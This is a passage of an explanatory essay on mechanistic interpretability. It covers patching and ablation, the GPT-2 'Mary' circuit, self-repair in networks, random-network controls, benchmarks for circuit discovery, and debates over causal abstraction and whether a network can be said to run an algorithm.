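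The neuron also has to do the same thing in all three experiments. If a touch makes it fire in bursts but the experimenter stimulates it with a steady 80 pulses a second, the worm's reaction would not show what the bursts do. Overstimulation can also kill the neuron, while brushing the worm with a hair never does.

Some philosophers think this reply gives up too much. *Rethinking interlevel experiments* argues that it avoids the incoherence only by reducing the relation between part and whole to causal mediation. Baumgartner and Casini (2025), in *Constitution, Non-Causal Explanation, and Demarcation*, deny that the new test keeps the spirit of the old one. The new test also doesn't settle where a system ends. If someone adds two numbers with a pocket calculator, the calculator is a causal link between the question and the answer, but a further argument is needed to show that it is part of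 that person's mechanism for adding. This matters less for a trained network, because researchers already know which quantities are inside it and in what order it computes them.

Craver and colleagues accept that their test misses some parts. The bottom bracket of a bicycle holds the spindle that joins the pedals, and the bicycle won't work without it. But pedalling doesn't change the bracket, and nobody can make the bicycle move by stimulating the bracket. The test also misses redundant parts. If a surgeon removes one of a person's kidneys, the other can usually keep the blood at the right concentration, so the experiment produces no detectable effect.

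The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a rival definition that handles kidneys better. It counts a part as relevant if it is a non-redundant member of some set of parts that is sufficient for the phenomenon, even if other sets would also be sufficient. The left kidney qualifies because it is indispensable in a set that leaves out the right one. This suggests that a researcher who wants to find out what one kidney does should first disable the other. Researchers who study neural networks have had to adopt similar methods.

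### Ablation and patching

An experimenter can set any activation in a network to any value, which makes these tests much easier than in a worm. Suppose a language model has to complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the right answer is "Mary". The model gives every token a score, called a logit, before it assigns probabilities, so a convenient measure of success is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". A difference of 3.56 means "Mary" is about 35 times as probable as "John".

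To test one attention head by patching, a researcher would:

1. run the model on the original sentence and record the logit difference, *Y*(original);
2. run it on a second sentence with the same structure but three unrelated names, record the difference between the same two logits, *Y*(other), and store the head's output;
3. run the original sentence again with the stored output in place of the head's own, let the later layers recompute, and record *Y*(patched).

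The normalised effect is then

effect = (*Y*(original) − *Y*(patched)) / (*Y*(original) − *Y*(other)).

If the value is 4 for the original sentence, 0 for the other sentence and 3 after patching, the effect is (4 − 3)/(4 − 0), or 0.25, which means that replacing this head removes a quarter of the model's preference for "Mary".

Researchers can also patch in the opposite direction, by running the network on the second sentence and inserting the head's output from the original. If this raises the difference from 0 to 2.4, the head restores 0.6 of the preference. The first direction tests whether the head is necessary, and the second tests whether it is sufficient given everything else in the network. The two tests can give opposite results. If either of two heads is enough for the task, removing one has an effect of 0 and restoring one has an effect of 1. These values are reversed if the task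 needs both heads.

Ablation works like patching, except that the researcher replaces the head's output with a fixed value. Zero is the simplest choice, but the head may never produce zero in normal use. Suppose one number in its output is 5.2 for "Mary" and 4.8 for "John". Setting this number to the average removes only the difference between the names, whereas setting it to 0 also removes a constant 5 that later layers may rely on. An unnatural value may show what happens when something breaks, not what the part normally does. The worm experiments had to match for a similar reason.

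### The circuit that completes "Mary"

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) is the best-known use of these methods. It examines how GPT-2 small, an OpenAI model with 144 attention heads, completes sentences like the one about Mary and John. Mary is the indirect object of that sentence, so researchers call the task indirect object identification. Across 100,000 examples, the model gave the right name a higher logit than the wrong one 99.3 per cent of the time, with an average difference of 3.56.

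A simple procedure gives the right answer: find the names, discard any that occurs twice, and output the one that remains. Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the output to look for heads that carry out these steps. They used path patching, which replaces a head's output only along chosen routes, to test which later parts of the network the head affects.

They found 26 heads and sorted them into seven classes. Duplicate-token heads detect that "John" has occurred before. Induction heads detect the same repetition in a different way, with help from heads that carry information about the previous token. S-inhibition heads (S stands for "subject") pass this information to the end of the sentence, where it makes the name-mover heads attend less to "John". The name movers then copy the remaining name to the output. Two negative name movers work against the right answer, perhaps because a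 less confident model has a lower loss when it is wrong. The researchers discovered the remaining class, the backup name movers, only when they tried to break the circuit.

Wang and colleagues first tested the circuit for faithfulness, meaning whether it can do the task by itself. They replaced the output of every attention head outside the circuit with its average over sentences with unrelated names. The logit difference fell by only 0.46, so the circuit achieved 87 per cent of the full model's performance. But they left the blocks of units between the attention layers running. The model couldn't do the task when all of those blocks except the first were removed, so the circuit's 26 heads are only part of the mechanism.

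Faithfulness also can't show that a circuit is missing a duplicate route. Suppose a model has two routes to the answer, and either one alone is enough for a logit difference of 4. A circuit with only the first route scores 4, the same as the whole model, although it leaves out half the mechanism. Removing the first route from both reveals the omission, because the circuit then scores 0 while the model still scores 4.

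Wang and colleagues turned this into a test of completeness. For any set of heads *K* in the circuit, they measured

incompleteness = |*F*(circuit without *K*) − *F*(model without *K*)|,

where *F* is the average logit difference. A complete circuit should keep this number small for every *K*. It stayed small when they removed random sets or whole classes of heads. But when they built up *K* one step at a time to make the gap as large as possible, it reached 3.09, or 87 per cent of the model's original score. The circuit therefore imitates the intact model well but can behave very differently from the model once both have lost the same heads.

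When the researchers removed all three name movers at once, the logit difference fell by only 5 per cent, because eight backup heads made up for the loss. But a circuit without the backup and negative heads was at least as faithful as the full one, and its score differed from the model's by only 0.1. Faithfulness alone would therefore have been no reason to include these heads.

The circuit helped the researchers predict a mistake. Because it relies on detecting the repeated name, they expected repeating both names to cause errors. When they inserted "Mary had a good day" before the last sentence, the model gave the wrong name a higher probability than the right one 23 per cent of the time, compared with 0.4 per cent when the inserted sentence repeated "John" instead. The researchers admit that someone could have thought of this test without knowing the circuit.

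### Networks that repair themselves

Other researchers found similar compensation elsewhere and named it the Hydra effect, after the monster that grew new heads when someone cut one off. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, tested whether it also happens with ordinary text. They compared what a head itself adds to the logit of the correct next token, its direct effect, with what the model loses when the head's output comes from unrelated text:

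self-repair = change in logit − change in the head's direct effect.

If a head contributes 0.5 to a logit and replacing its output lowers that logit by 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5), or 0.3. Changes later in the network made up for more than half the loss.

Rushing and Nanda found self-repair in several families of models, especially for heads in later layers. But it was usually incomplete and varied greatly from one token to the next. For some tokens, the model's prediction even improved after they replaced a helpful head.

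Some of this repair comes from rescaling rather than from backup parts. Before a model computes its logits, it divides the final vector by a measure of the vector's size. Removing a head whose output points in a similar direction to the rest of the vector makes the vector smaller, so what is left is divided by a smaller number and comes out larger. Suppose the correct token has a logit of 10, of which a head contributes 0.5. Without the head the logit would be 9.5, but if the smaller divisor raises everything by 2 per cent, the result is 9.69. The logit has fallen by 0.31 instead of 0.5, although no other part has replaced the head's contribution. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this rescaling could account for about 30 per cent of self-repair.

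Self-repair makes it risky to rank parts by how much damage their removal does. *Slaying the Hydra* (Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues, 2026) compares the problem to a standard puzzle about causation. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's arrives first and breaks it. If she hadn't thrown, Billy's rock would have broken the bottle anyway, so her throw seems to have made no difference. But if we hold fixed the fact that Billy's rock never hits, the bottle breaks only if Suzy throws.

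The researchers did the same with the GPT-2 circuit. When they patched a group of heads in the ordinary way, the name movers scored 0.14 and their backups 0.74, as if the backups contributed most of the effect. They then held various later heads at their original values so that they couldn't react to the patch. The name movers now scored 1.16 and the backups 0.60. This follows the rule drawn from the kidney example, and the scores are now in the order one would expect from the intact model.

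### What a part does

Even an accurate measure of how much a part matters doesn't show what the part does. Hu and colleagues give an example from studies of zebra finches. When experimenters suddenly silence one of the brain regions involved in song, the bird's singing breaks down, but if they permanently destroy the same region, the bird loses its song only temporarily. The likely explanation is that sudden silencing also disturbs downstream circuits, which can produce the song once they recover. The immediate effect is therefore a poor measure of what the region itself contributes.

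A network's weights stay fixed during an ablation, so it can't recover over several days as a bird does. Its self-repair happens within a single run. But an ablation can also disturb later layers, so a fall in performance may mean, as in the finch, either that the part performed the task or that its sudden absence disrupted the parts that do.

Finding information in a network doesn't show that the network uses it, as with the circle for the days of the week. Researchers often look for information with a probe, a small classifier trained to predict some property, such as whether a noun is plural, from a network's activations. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models Part II* (Millière and Buckner, 2024) compares this to throwing block letters into a pond. Someone with a good enough instrument might work out the word from the ripples, but the pond doesn't use that information. Similarly,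 Hu and colleagues report that researchers can decode an object's category from activity across much of the human visual system, but only some of that activity predicts how people categorise the object.

Hu and colleagues therefore separate several claims that need different evidence. A probe can show that information is present, and changing the information can show whether the network uses it. To find a part's role, researchers need an experiment where rival accounts of that role predict different results. To find how the parts are organised, they may have to disturb several at once, as the experimenters did when they silenced both sides of the motor area in mice.

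The circuit for "Mary" shows why finding out what a part does takes a separate experiment from finding out whether the model uses it. The duplicate-token and induction heads could pass on which name is repeated ("John") or where it first occurred. Removing the heads would harm the model in either case, so Wang and colleagues instead patched in these heads' outputs from other sentences. Patching in different position information reduced the logit difference by at least 88 per cent as much as patching the S-inhibition heads did. Changing the repeated name but keeping its position reduced it by less than 8 per cent as much. The heads therefore mainly pass on the name's position.

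Wang and colleagues next tested how the S-inhibition heads use this position. When they patched only the route from these heads to the name movers, the name movers attended more to the first "John". This shows that the S-inhibition heads change what the name movers copy. The evidence for other parts of the circuit is weaker. For lack of time, the researchers didn't check the weights to confirm that the duplicate-token heads compare tokens and copy positions.

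### Explanations of networks that have learned nothing

In 2009 researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and analysed the results with methods that were common at the time. The analysis found spots in the salmon's brain that seemed to respond to the photographs. Analysing a brain scan involves many separate tests, and if each has a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm, a thousand tests will produce about fifty false alarms. The researchers had deliberately left out the usual correction for running so many tests.

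Méloux and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, argue that research on neural networks has the same problem, in a form that is harder to fix. They gave BERT, a Google language model from 2018, random weights, so that it had learned nothing, and ran 300 sentences from film reviews through it. Some of its activations correlated with whether a review was positive, and a probe could predict this better than chance.

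Correcting for the number of tests would remove the weak correlations. The probe's success is harder to dismiss, because even random weights pass on a lot of information about the words in a sentence. The probe found real information, but it would be wrong to conclude that the network had learned to recognise sentiment. Méloux and colleagues also list studies in which sparse autoencoders and methods for finding circuits gave plausible explanations of random networks.

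Méloux and colleagues recommend running the same analysis on networks or data that lack the supposed mechanism. A researcher can randomise all of a network's weights, or only those in one block, to see whether the result depends on what that block learned. Shuffling the labels shows whether a probe would find a pattern even in arbitrary labels. Rotating the activations at random tests whether a result depends on particular neurons, and using a partly trained copy tests whether it depends on the later stages of training. These controls can require little computation. If a trained network scores higher than all 20 randomised ones, the probability of this happening by chance is one in 21, or just under 5 per cent. Méloux and colleagues also recommend that researchers state which behaviour and inputs they are explaining, how inaccurate the explanation is, and whether other explanations fit equally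 well.

Comparison with a random network is a weak test, as Méloux and colleagues acknowledge. Passing it shows that a finding depends on training but not that the explanation is correct. It would hardly test the circuit that completes "Mary", because a randomly initialised GPT-2 has no systematic preference for the right name, which leaves nothing to explain. A more demanding control is to remove the same number of randomly chosen parts from the trained model.

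In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) used this control on five models and six tasks, including addition, logic and science questions. They found the circuits with two faster approximations to patching. Exact patching needs a separate run for each part, but the approximations estimate the effect of every part at once by multiplying the change in its activation by the slope of the outcome. If an activation changes by 3 and the outcome rises by 0.1 for each unit, the estimated effect is 0.3. The estimate is good only if the slope stays roughly constant, so one of the two methods averages the slope over several points between the two inputs.

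For most tasks, removing a circuit made of attention heads and whole blocks of units did more damage than removing a random set of the same size and kind. These circuits were also consistent across examples of a task. With one of the methods, parts found in the circuits for at least half of a task's examples typically made up 89 per cent of the circuit for a single example. But removing another task's circuit lowered accuracy almost as much as removing the task's own, with an average difference of 0.7 percentage points. The circuits for different tasks consisted largely of the same blocks. Circuits made of individual neurons were much more specific to their tasks, but the neurons varied so much between examples that the equivalent of the 89 per cent figure was about 4 per cent.

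A part can belong to more than one mechanism, so the overlap doesn't prove that the blocks are irrelevant to any of the tasks. But we learn little from finding them about how the model does one task in particular. A result from Li and Subramani is more worrying for the methods themselves, because the choice of method affected the circuit more than the choice of task did. They measured how much two circuits overlap on a scale from 0 to 1. Two methods applied to the same task gave circuits with an overlap of 0.23, while one of those methods applied to two different tasks gave an overlap of 0.56.

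### How well automatic methods find circuits

*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and Wiegreffe, 2025), a benchmark for mechanistic interpretability, compared methods for finding circuits by how faithful their circuits were at different sizes. The best methods either estimated effects from slopes, as above, or trained a mask that marks which parts to keep. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* reports that in a competition based on the benchmark later that year, the most successful entries combined several methods or filtered out parts whose effects were unstable.

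In October 2026, Vaidyanathan and colleagues supplemented faithfulness with two measures. The first, which they call kill, is the proportion of the model's performance that disappears when they patch the circuit itself. The second, net, is kill minus the average damage the same patch does to other tasks. If patching a circuit takes away 0.8 of the performance on its own task and an average of 0.2 on the others, its net score is 0.6.

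They also introduced JuntaLearner, a method that patches many heads at once and gradually learns which sets matter. Because it starts with large sets, it can catch a head and its backup together. They tested it on five tasks in each of three models, the largest being Llama-3.1-8B. The scores below are averages weighted toward small circuits, and higher is better.

| Method | Kill | Faithfulness | Net |
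|---|---|---|---|
| JuntaLearner, adjusted for each task | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.54 |
| JuntaLearner, one setting per model | 0.65 | 0.59 | 0.48 |
| Exact patching, one head at a time | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.47 |
| Matryoshka Attribution | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.36 |
| Slope estimates averaged over several points | 0.51 | 0.48 | 0.29 |

With one setting per model, JuntaLearner is hardly better than patching heads one at a time. Its clearest advantage is speed on the largest model, where the slowest task took about 15 minutes, compared with 97 minutes for exact patching. It was slower on the two smaller models. Holding later heads fixed, which had put the name movers back ahead of their backups, made all three scores worse on GPT-2 and Llama and improved only the net score on Qwen3. So a technique that clarifies a known circuit doesn't necessarily help to find a new one.

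Which method does better also depends on the measure. Matryoshka Attribution learns by patching everything outside a circuit, which is how researchers measure faithfulness, while JuntaLearner patches the circuit itself, which is how they measure kill. When Vaidyanathan and colleagues ran both on the *MIB* benchmark, Matryoshka Attribution did better on faithfulness if the measure rewarded circuits for high performance. But many of its circuits outperformed the whole model, which can happen when a circuit leaves out parts that work against the right answer, such as the negative name movers. Under a measure that penalises any departure from the model's own performance, JuntaLearner scored a total of 9.1 over twelve combinations of model and task, and Matryoshka Attribution scored 1.0. The second measure is more appropriate for explaining what the model does, because a circuit that outperforms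 the model does not describe it accurately.

All of these scores assess which parts belong to a circuit. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) points out that existing benchmarks don't test whether explanations of what those parts do are correct, and proposes one that does. Researchers still work out most of these explanations by hand, as they did for the 26 heads in GPT-2.

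## When a network can be said to carry out an algorithm

Patching showed that 26 attention heads help GPT-2 complete a sentence with "Mary". Saying that the network runs a procedure, such as discarding the repeated name and outputting the other one, is a stronger claim. It requires that something in the network correspond to each step, and that these things affect one another as the steps do. The theory of causal abstraction makes this requirement an exact condition that researchers can test. But almost any network meets the condition for almost any algorithm unless researchers limit how they match the two.

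### Causal models

*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) describes both the algorithm and the network as causal models. A causal model is a set of variables, each with a range of possible values and a rule that computes its value from the values of other variables. To run the model, we fix the inputs and apply the rules in order. Programs, logic circuits and neural networks all fit this description. In a neural network, the variables are activations and the rules are weighted sums followed by simple functions.

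An intervention replaces a variable's rule with a fixed value. The variable then no longer depends on earlier variables, and later variables take the new value as input. If a variable records whether two objects match, setting it to "yes" makes the rest of the model compute as if they matched.

To compare a detailed model *L*, such as a network, with a simpler model *H*, such as an algorithm, we need two translations. One, *τ*, turns states of *L* into states of *H*. The other, *ω*, turns interventions on *L* into interventions on *H*. The algorithm is an abstraction of the network if, for every intervention *i* that *ω* covers,

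*τ*(result of running *L* with *i*) = result of running *H* with *ω*(*i*).

In other words, running the network under an intervention and then translating the result gives the same answer as translating the intervention and then running the algorithm under it. The translation *τ* can leave out most details of the network, but what it keeps must be correct even when an experimenter intervenes. In the simplest case, *τ* assigns a separate group of units to each variable in the algorithm and ignores the rest.

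### Two pairs of objects

Psychologists use a task in which a subject compares two pairs of objects. The correct answer is "yes" if the objects match in both pairs or differ in both pairs, and "no" if they match in only one. For example, the answer is "yes" for two squares and two circles, and also for a square with a circle and a star with a triangle. It is "no" for two squares and a star with a triangle. Chimpanzees have succeeded at this task, but pigeons have not.

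Geiger and colleagues use a simple algorithm for the task. Each object is 0 or 1, and the algorithm computes

*B*₁ = 1 if *A*₁ = *A*₂, otherwise 0,

*B*₂ = 1 if *A*₃ = *A*₄, otherwise 0,

*C* = 1 if *B*₁ = *B*₂, otherwise 0.

They also wrote down the weights of a small network that does the same task. Its first layer compares the objects within each pair:

*h*₁ = max(0, *x*₁ − *x*₂), *h*₂ = max(0, *x*₂ − *x*₁), *h*₃ = max(0, *x*₃ − *x*₄), *h*₄ = max(0, *x*₄ − *x*₃).

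If the first two objects are the same, *h*₁ and *h*₂ are both 0, and if they differ, one of them is 1. The second layer compares the pairs:

*g*₁ = max(0, *h*₁ + *h*₂ − *h*₃ − *h*₄), *g*₂ = max(0, *h*₃ + *h*₄ − *h*₁ − *h*₂), *g*₃ = *h*₁ + *h*₂, *g*₄ = *h*₃ + *h*₄.

The output is

*y* = max(0, *g*₁ + *g*₂ − 0.99*g*₃ − 0.99*g*₄).

If exactly one pair differs, *y* is 1 − 0.99 = 0.01. If both pairs match, *y* is 0. If both differ, the total is −1.98, which the last step turns into 0. An output of 0 therefore means "yes" and a positive output means "no". The minus signs are essential because, with weights of +0.99, two differing pairs would give 1.98, which would wrongly mean "no".

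The translation sets *B*₁ to 1 if *h*₁ = *h*₂, *B*₂ to 1 if *h*₃ = *h*₄, and *C* to 1 if *y* is 0. It ignores the second layer. To test it, we can run the network on one input, called the base, and replace some of its hidden values with the values they take on another input, called the source. This operation, called an interchange intervention, is the same as patching, but here the result has to match the algorithm's prediction.

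| Run | *h*₁, *h*₂, *h*₃, *h*₄ | *y* | *B*₁, *B*₂ | *C* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input (1,1,0,1) | 0, 0, 0, 1 | 0.01 | 1, 0 | 0 (no) |
| Input (0,0,1,1) | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 1, 1 | 1 (yes) |
| Input (1,1,0,1), second pair's hidden values from (0,0,1,1) | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 1, 1 | 1 (yes) |
| Input (0,1,1,1) | 0, 1, 0, 0 | 0.01 | 0, 1 | 0 (no) |
| Input (1,1,0,1), first pair's hidden values from (0,1,1,1) | 0, 1, 0, 1 | 0 | 0, 0 | 1 (yes) |

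In the third row, the replacement changes *h*₄ from 1 to 0 and the network's answer from "no" to "yes". In the algorithm, the matching intervention changes *B*₂ from 0 to 1, and *C* changes in the same way. The last row is a harder test because the base and the source both give "no" but the combination gives "yes", so the network can't have copied this answer from either run.

*Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) sets out the full theory and uses a larger version of this network, with three shapes instead of two values. The network has 81 possible inputs, so there are 6,561 ways to choose a base and a source for one variable, and 531,441 ways to choose a base and separate sources for both. The paper's code confirmed that the network and the algorithm always agree. A trained network rarely matches an algorithm this well, so researchers usually report interchange intervention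 accuracy, the proportion of these replacements after which the network gives the answer that the algorithm predicts.

### Rotating the coordinates

The network above has separate units for each pair because people chose its weights. When researchers trained a network on the same task, they couldn't find groups of units that corresponded to *B*₁ and *B*₂. They did find the two variables after rotating the coordinates of a hidden layer.

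A smaller example shows why this can be necessary. Suppose a network has to output 1 only when both of its inputs are 1, and its two hidden units contain the inputs rotated by 20 degrees:

*y*₁ = 0.94*x*₁ + 0.34*x*₂, *y*₂ = −0.34*x*₁ + 0.94*x*₂.

The output unit computes 1.28*y*₁ + 0.60*y*₂, which equals *x*₁ + *x*₂, and outputs 1 if the total is 2. The hidden values *y*₁ and *y*₂ are 0.94 and −0.34 for the input (1,0), and 0.34 and 0.94 for (0,1). An experimenter who wants to replace only the second input might copy *y*₂ from the (0,1) run into the (1,0) run. This gives hidden values of 0.94 and 0.94 and a total of about 1.77, so the network still outputs 0, although it should output 1 for (1,1).

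The copy failed because the network stores the two variables along directions rather than in single units, so each hidden unit mixes both inputs. If the experimenter first rotates the hidden values back, they become (1,0) and (0,1). Replacing the second coordinate gives (1,1), and rotating forward again gives hidden values of 1.28 and 0.60. The total is then 2, and the network outputs 1 as expected.

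Nobody knows the right rotation for a real network in advance, so distributed alignment search finds one by gradient descent. Training adjusts the rotation, but not the network's weights, until interchange interventions produce the outputs that the algorithm predicts. Researchers then measure accuracy on pairs of inputs not used in training.

Geiger and colleagues allow any reversible change of coordinates at this stage, because it loses no information about the network's state. They argue that a system runs an algorithm only if the algorithm is an abstraction of the system after some such change. They leave open whether this condition is also sufficient.

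### Walls that run programs

Philosophers had already encountered the problem with permissive translations. In 1992 John Searle wrote that the wall behind him was running the word processor WordStar, because some pattern in the movement of its molecules has the same structure as the program. If every wall runs every program, we learn nothing about a brain from the claim that it runs one. Hilary Putnam had made a similar argument in 1988.

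Suppose a program alternates between two states, A and B, and a wall passes through four physical states that never repeat, *p*₁ to *p*₄. If we define "A" as "*p*₁ or *p*₃" and "B" as "*p*₂ or *p*₄", the wall goes through A, B, A and B, just like the program.

David Chalmers replied in 1996 that matching a single sequence of a program's states isn't enough to run the program. The match must also hold for what the system would have done in other states or with other inputs, and each part of the program's state must correspond to a separate part of the system. The wall doesn't qualify because the definition of A and B covers only what happened. It doesn't imply that moving some molecules, as the equivalent of typing a different letter, would lead to the states that WordStar would then have reached.

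Causal abstraction seems to meet both of Chalmers's demands, because it requires separate variables and covers interventions that would never occur in normal use. But a change of coordinates can bring the problem back. Geiger and colleagues give an example with two units:

*d*₁ = 1 if *A*₁ = *A*₂, otherwise 0,

*d*₂ = 1 if the two pairs are alike, otherwise 0.

The system copies *d*₂ to its output in a single step, without using *d*₁. Yet we can define *B*₁ as *d*₁, and *B*₂ as 1 if *d*₁ = *d*₂ and 0 otherwise. This change of coordinates is reversible, and after it the system meets the condition for the two-step algorithm.

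For the input (1,1,0,1), *d*₁ is 1 and *d*₂ is 0, so *B*₂ is 0. To set *B*₂ to 1 without changing *B*₁, the experimenter must make *d*₂ equal to *d*₁, which changes the output to 1. This result matches the algorithm's prediction, but only because the experimenter compared the two pairs when intervening, since the system itself never compares *B*₁ with *B*₂.

### Fitting any algorithm to any network

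Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that this can happen very generally. If researchers may use any reversible change of coordinates, every algorithm for a task is an abstraction of every network that solves it, under five assumptions:

1. The possible inputs can be put in a list, as all finite texts can.
2. Every layer keeps enough information to distinguish any two inputs.
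3. In every layer, some hidden state leads to each possible output.
4. The network has enough units, in a suitable order, to hold the algorithm's variables.
5. The network solves the task.

The result depends mainly on the second and third assumptions. If a hidden state identifies the input, a complicated enough translation can compute the value of any variable in any algorithm from that state. After the experimenter changes a variable, the translation has to turn the changed values back into a hidden state, and it can map them to one that produces whatever output the algorithm prescribes. The translation therefore carries out the algorithm's computation, as the experimenter did in the two-unit system.

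Proving that such translations exist doesn't show that anyone could find them in practice, so Sutter and colleagues tried to learn them. They compared single neurons, rotations, and non-linear translations built from reversible neural networks. In a small network trained on the task with two pairs, rotations matched the two-step algorithm much less well in the third layer than in earlier ones. An experimenter might take this to show where the network stores the intermediate results. With non-linear translations, however, the match was nearly perfect in every layer. The most complex translations also achieved more than 80 per cent accuracy on networks with random weights, where guessing would give about 50 per cent.

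They then tested the task of completing "Mary", using an algorithm with a single intermediate variable that recorded the order of the names in the sentence. The networks came from Pythia, a family of open language models, and had between 31 million and 410 million weights. With random weights, networks of every size could be matched perfectly to the algorithm by non-linear translations. The two smallest never learned the task, but these translations could still match them to the algorithm after training, though less accurately. The largest model began to do the task after about 3,000 training steps. A complex translation matched it to the algorithm almost perfectly from the start, while rotations did so only late in training, roughly in step with the model's performance.

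The one exception was an algorithm that copies the first object and then computes the answer in one step, for which accuracy stayed near 50 per cent with every kind of translation. Sutter and colleagues think this happened because their reversible networks were too small. Geiger and colleagues take it as a sign of how contrived the necessary translations are. Despite this exception, the results for random language models show that high accuracy is weak evidence when the translation is very flexible.

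### Restricting the translation

The obvious remedy is to allow only simple translations, such as rotations. These are preferable because the next part of a network usually begins with weighted sums, so it can use information stored along a direction without further processing. The rest of the network may be unable to use information that only a complicated function could recover.

However, some networks store information in more complicated ways. In 2024 Csordás and colleagues trained small recurrent networks, which process a sequence one step at a time, to repeat lists of symbols. A vector's direction recorded the symbol, and its length recorded the symbol's position in the list. A search limited to rotations would miss this arrangement. Geiger and colleagues know of no causal variable stored non-linearly in a pretrained large language model, so this limit may exclude little in those models.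 But researchers who adopt it can't use their results as evidence that networks store everything along directions.

Sutter and colleagues tend to favour linear translations because the translations' accuracy tracked the model's performance during training, but they couldn't justify this preference formally. Rotations sometimes scored higher than the network did on the task, which suggests that even a rotation can learn part of the task.

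A year later, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, showed that linear translations can also find variables that a network doesn't use. They imagine a language model with an extra unit that records whether a sentence is about a man or a woman but has no effect on anything. Suppose this unit is −2 for a man and 2 for a woman, and a second number determines the verb, where positive values give "are" and negative values give "is". "The man next to the counter" then gives the state (−2, −1) and "The woman next to the counter" gives (2, −1), so the model correctly outputs "is" for both.

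Now an experimenter rotates the coordinates by 45 degrees and replaces only the value along the diagonal. The two states differ by about 2.83 in that direction. Moving the man's state by this distance adds 2 to both numbers and gives (0, 1), so the model outputs "are". The verb changes because the diagonal combines a direction that separates the sentences with an unrelated direction that controls the verb. The experimenter could wrongly conclude that the model uses the subject's gender to choose between a singular and a plural verb.

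Sutter and colleagues found the same effect in real models. Their translations could rotate the hidden state and then apply any reversible linear function to two of its coordinates, which made them slightly more flexible than rotations alone. In Pythia-1B, such a translation made the gender of the subject control the number of the verb, although English has no such rule. They also tested an explanation that people had proposed, since nobody would propose this one.

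The *MIB* benchmark had suggested that language models might add two-digit numbers using a variable that records whether to carry. Earlier researchers couldn't find this variable in Llama-3.1-8B with rotations, but the more flexible translation seemed to find it, since inserting the variable's value from one sum into another worked well. For example, 27 + 64 needs a carry and 18 + 11 doesn't, so inserting the carry value from the second sum into the first should change the answer from 91 to 81.

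Sutter and colleagues then removed the two dimensions that the translation used. Accuracy fell only from 99.1 to 98.8 per cent, while removing two random dimensions left it at 99.12 per cent on average. About 45 per cent of such sums need a carry, so accuracy should have fallen much further if the model needed these dimensions to carry. Sutter and colleagues acknowledge that other parts of the model may have compensated. But they could also use the same carry information to shift answers by amounts other than ten, which would make no sense if the translation had found a real carrying step.

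Their theorem gives conditions under which a linear translation of this kind must exist, and they prove a similar result for rotations under stricter conditions. Limiting researchers to rotations therefore makes false matches harder to find but doesn't rule them out.

### Testing the translation on new inputs

Geiger and colleagues propose a different remedy. They keep the permissive definition of running an algorithm, but argue that some true claims that a system runs an algorithm don't explain much. A good explanation should help predict what the system will do with untested inputs. A child who succeeds at the task with shapes and faces by following the two-step algorithm should also succeed with up and down arrows, as long as they can tell the arrows apart. A child who had memorised answers for shapes and faces would probably fail.

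Some evidence supports this approach. The 2025 experiments on completing "Mary" used the same names for training and testing. The non-linear translation failed when the researchers tested it on different names, which suggests it had memorised facts about particular names. Geiger and colleagues also cite a 2025 study by Huang and colleagues, who used linear translations to find causal variables in language models. These variables helped predict whether a model would give the right answer on new variants of a task. In a task about whether a price lies between two numbers, for example, the new variant might give the price in Turkish lira instead of Canadian dollars.

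However, the translations in *Parasite Features* worked on held-out sentences and sums. A direction that separates men from women probably does so for many unfamiliar sentences too, so a false match can generalise quite well. New inputs are a good test for memorisation, but a researcher also has to check that the network depends on the variable in normal use. This requires either an ablation that allows for backup parts or a comparison of the direction that separates the inputs with the direction that changes the output. These two directions lined up for ordinary subject-verb agreement in Pythia-1B, but were at right angles in the false cases.

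### Counting the rivals

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked how many different explanations of one network pass the usual tests. They chose networks small enough to search exhaustively. Their main example has two inputs, two hidden layers of three units and one output, and computes XOR, which is true when exactly one input is true. One algorithm for XOR checks that at least one input is true and that they are not both true. Another checks whether only the first is true and whether only the second is true, and accepts either case.

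They searched in two ways. In the first, they started from the network, deleted every possible set of units and connections, and kept the circuits that still gave the right answers by themselves. They then looked for ways to interpret each remaining unit as a logic gate. For example, a unit that adds up the two inputs has the value 0, 1 or 2. It is a gate for "at least one" if both 1 and 2 count as true, and a gate for "both" if only 2 does. An interpretation counted only if each gate's value followed from the values of the gates before it. They found 85 circuits that worked perfectly, with an average of about 536 interpretations each, or 45,543 in total.

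Starting from two algorithms for XOR instead, they searched for groups of units that matched the intermediate steps with perfect interchange intervention accuracy. They found 159 matches, including some for each algorithm. Even after a researcher has chosen an algorithm, there can be several ways to match it to the network, as *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) also notes.

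Méloux and colleagues repeated the search on other small networks trained to compute simple logic gates:

| Method | Median explanations with 2 units per hidden layer | Median with 5 units per hidden layer |
|---|---|---|
| Find a circuit, then interpret it | 38 | 910,000 |
| Choose an algorithm, then look for it | 8 | 3,700 |

Fewer than 2 per cent of the trained networks had exactly one match with an algorithm, and none had exactly one interpreted circuit. The numbers of matches and circuits fell when a network had to learn several gates at once, but only up to four gates. In a larger network trained to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 working circuits.

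Some of these numbers exaggerate the disagreement. A circuit counted as perfect if it gave the right answers, so adding a harmless connection to a working circuit could produce another perfect one. Many of the 85 circuits may differ only in this way. The circuit search also lacked a completeness test like the one that exposed the gaps in the "Mary" circuit. On the other hand, the search considered only readings in which each gate corresponds to a single unit, so it missed others. The matches with algorithms are harder to dismiss, since they passed a test with interventions.

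We don't know how these numbers carry over to language models, where nobody can search exhaustively. A language model learns a huge number of tasks, which may leave fewer competing explanations of how it does each one, but it also has far more units, which may allow more.

### Whether an explanation has to be unique

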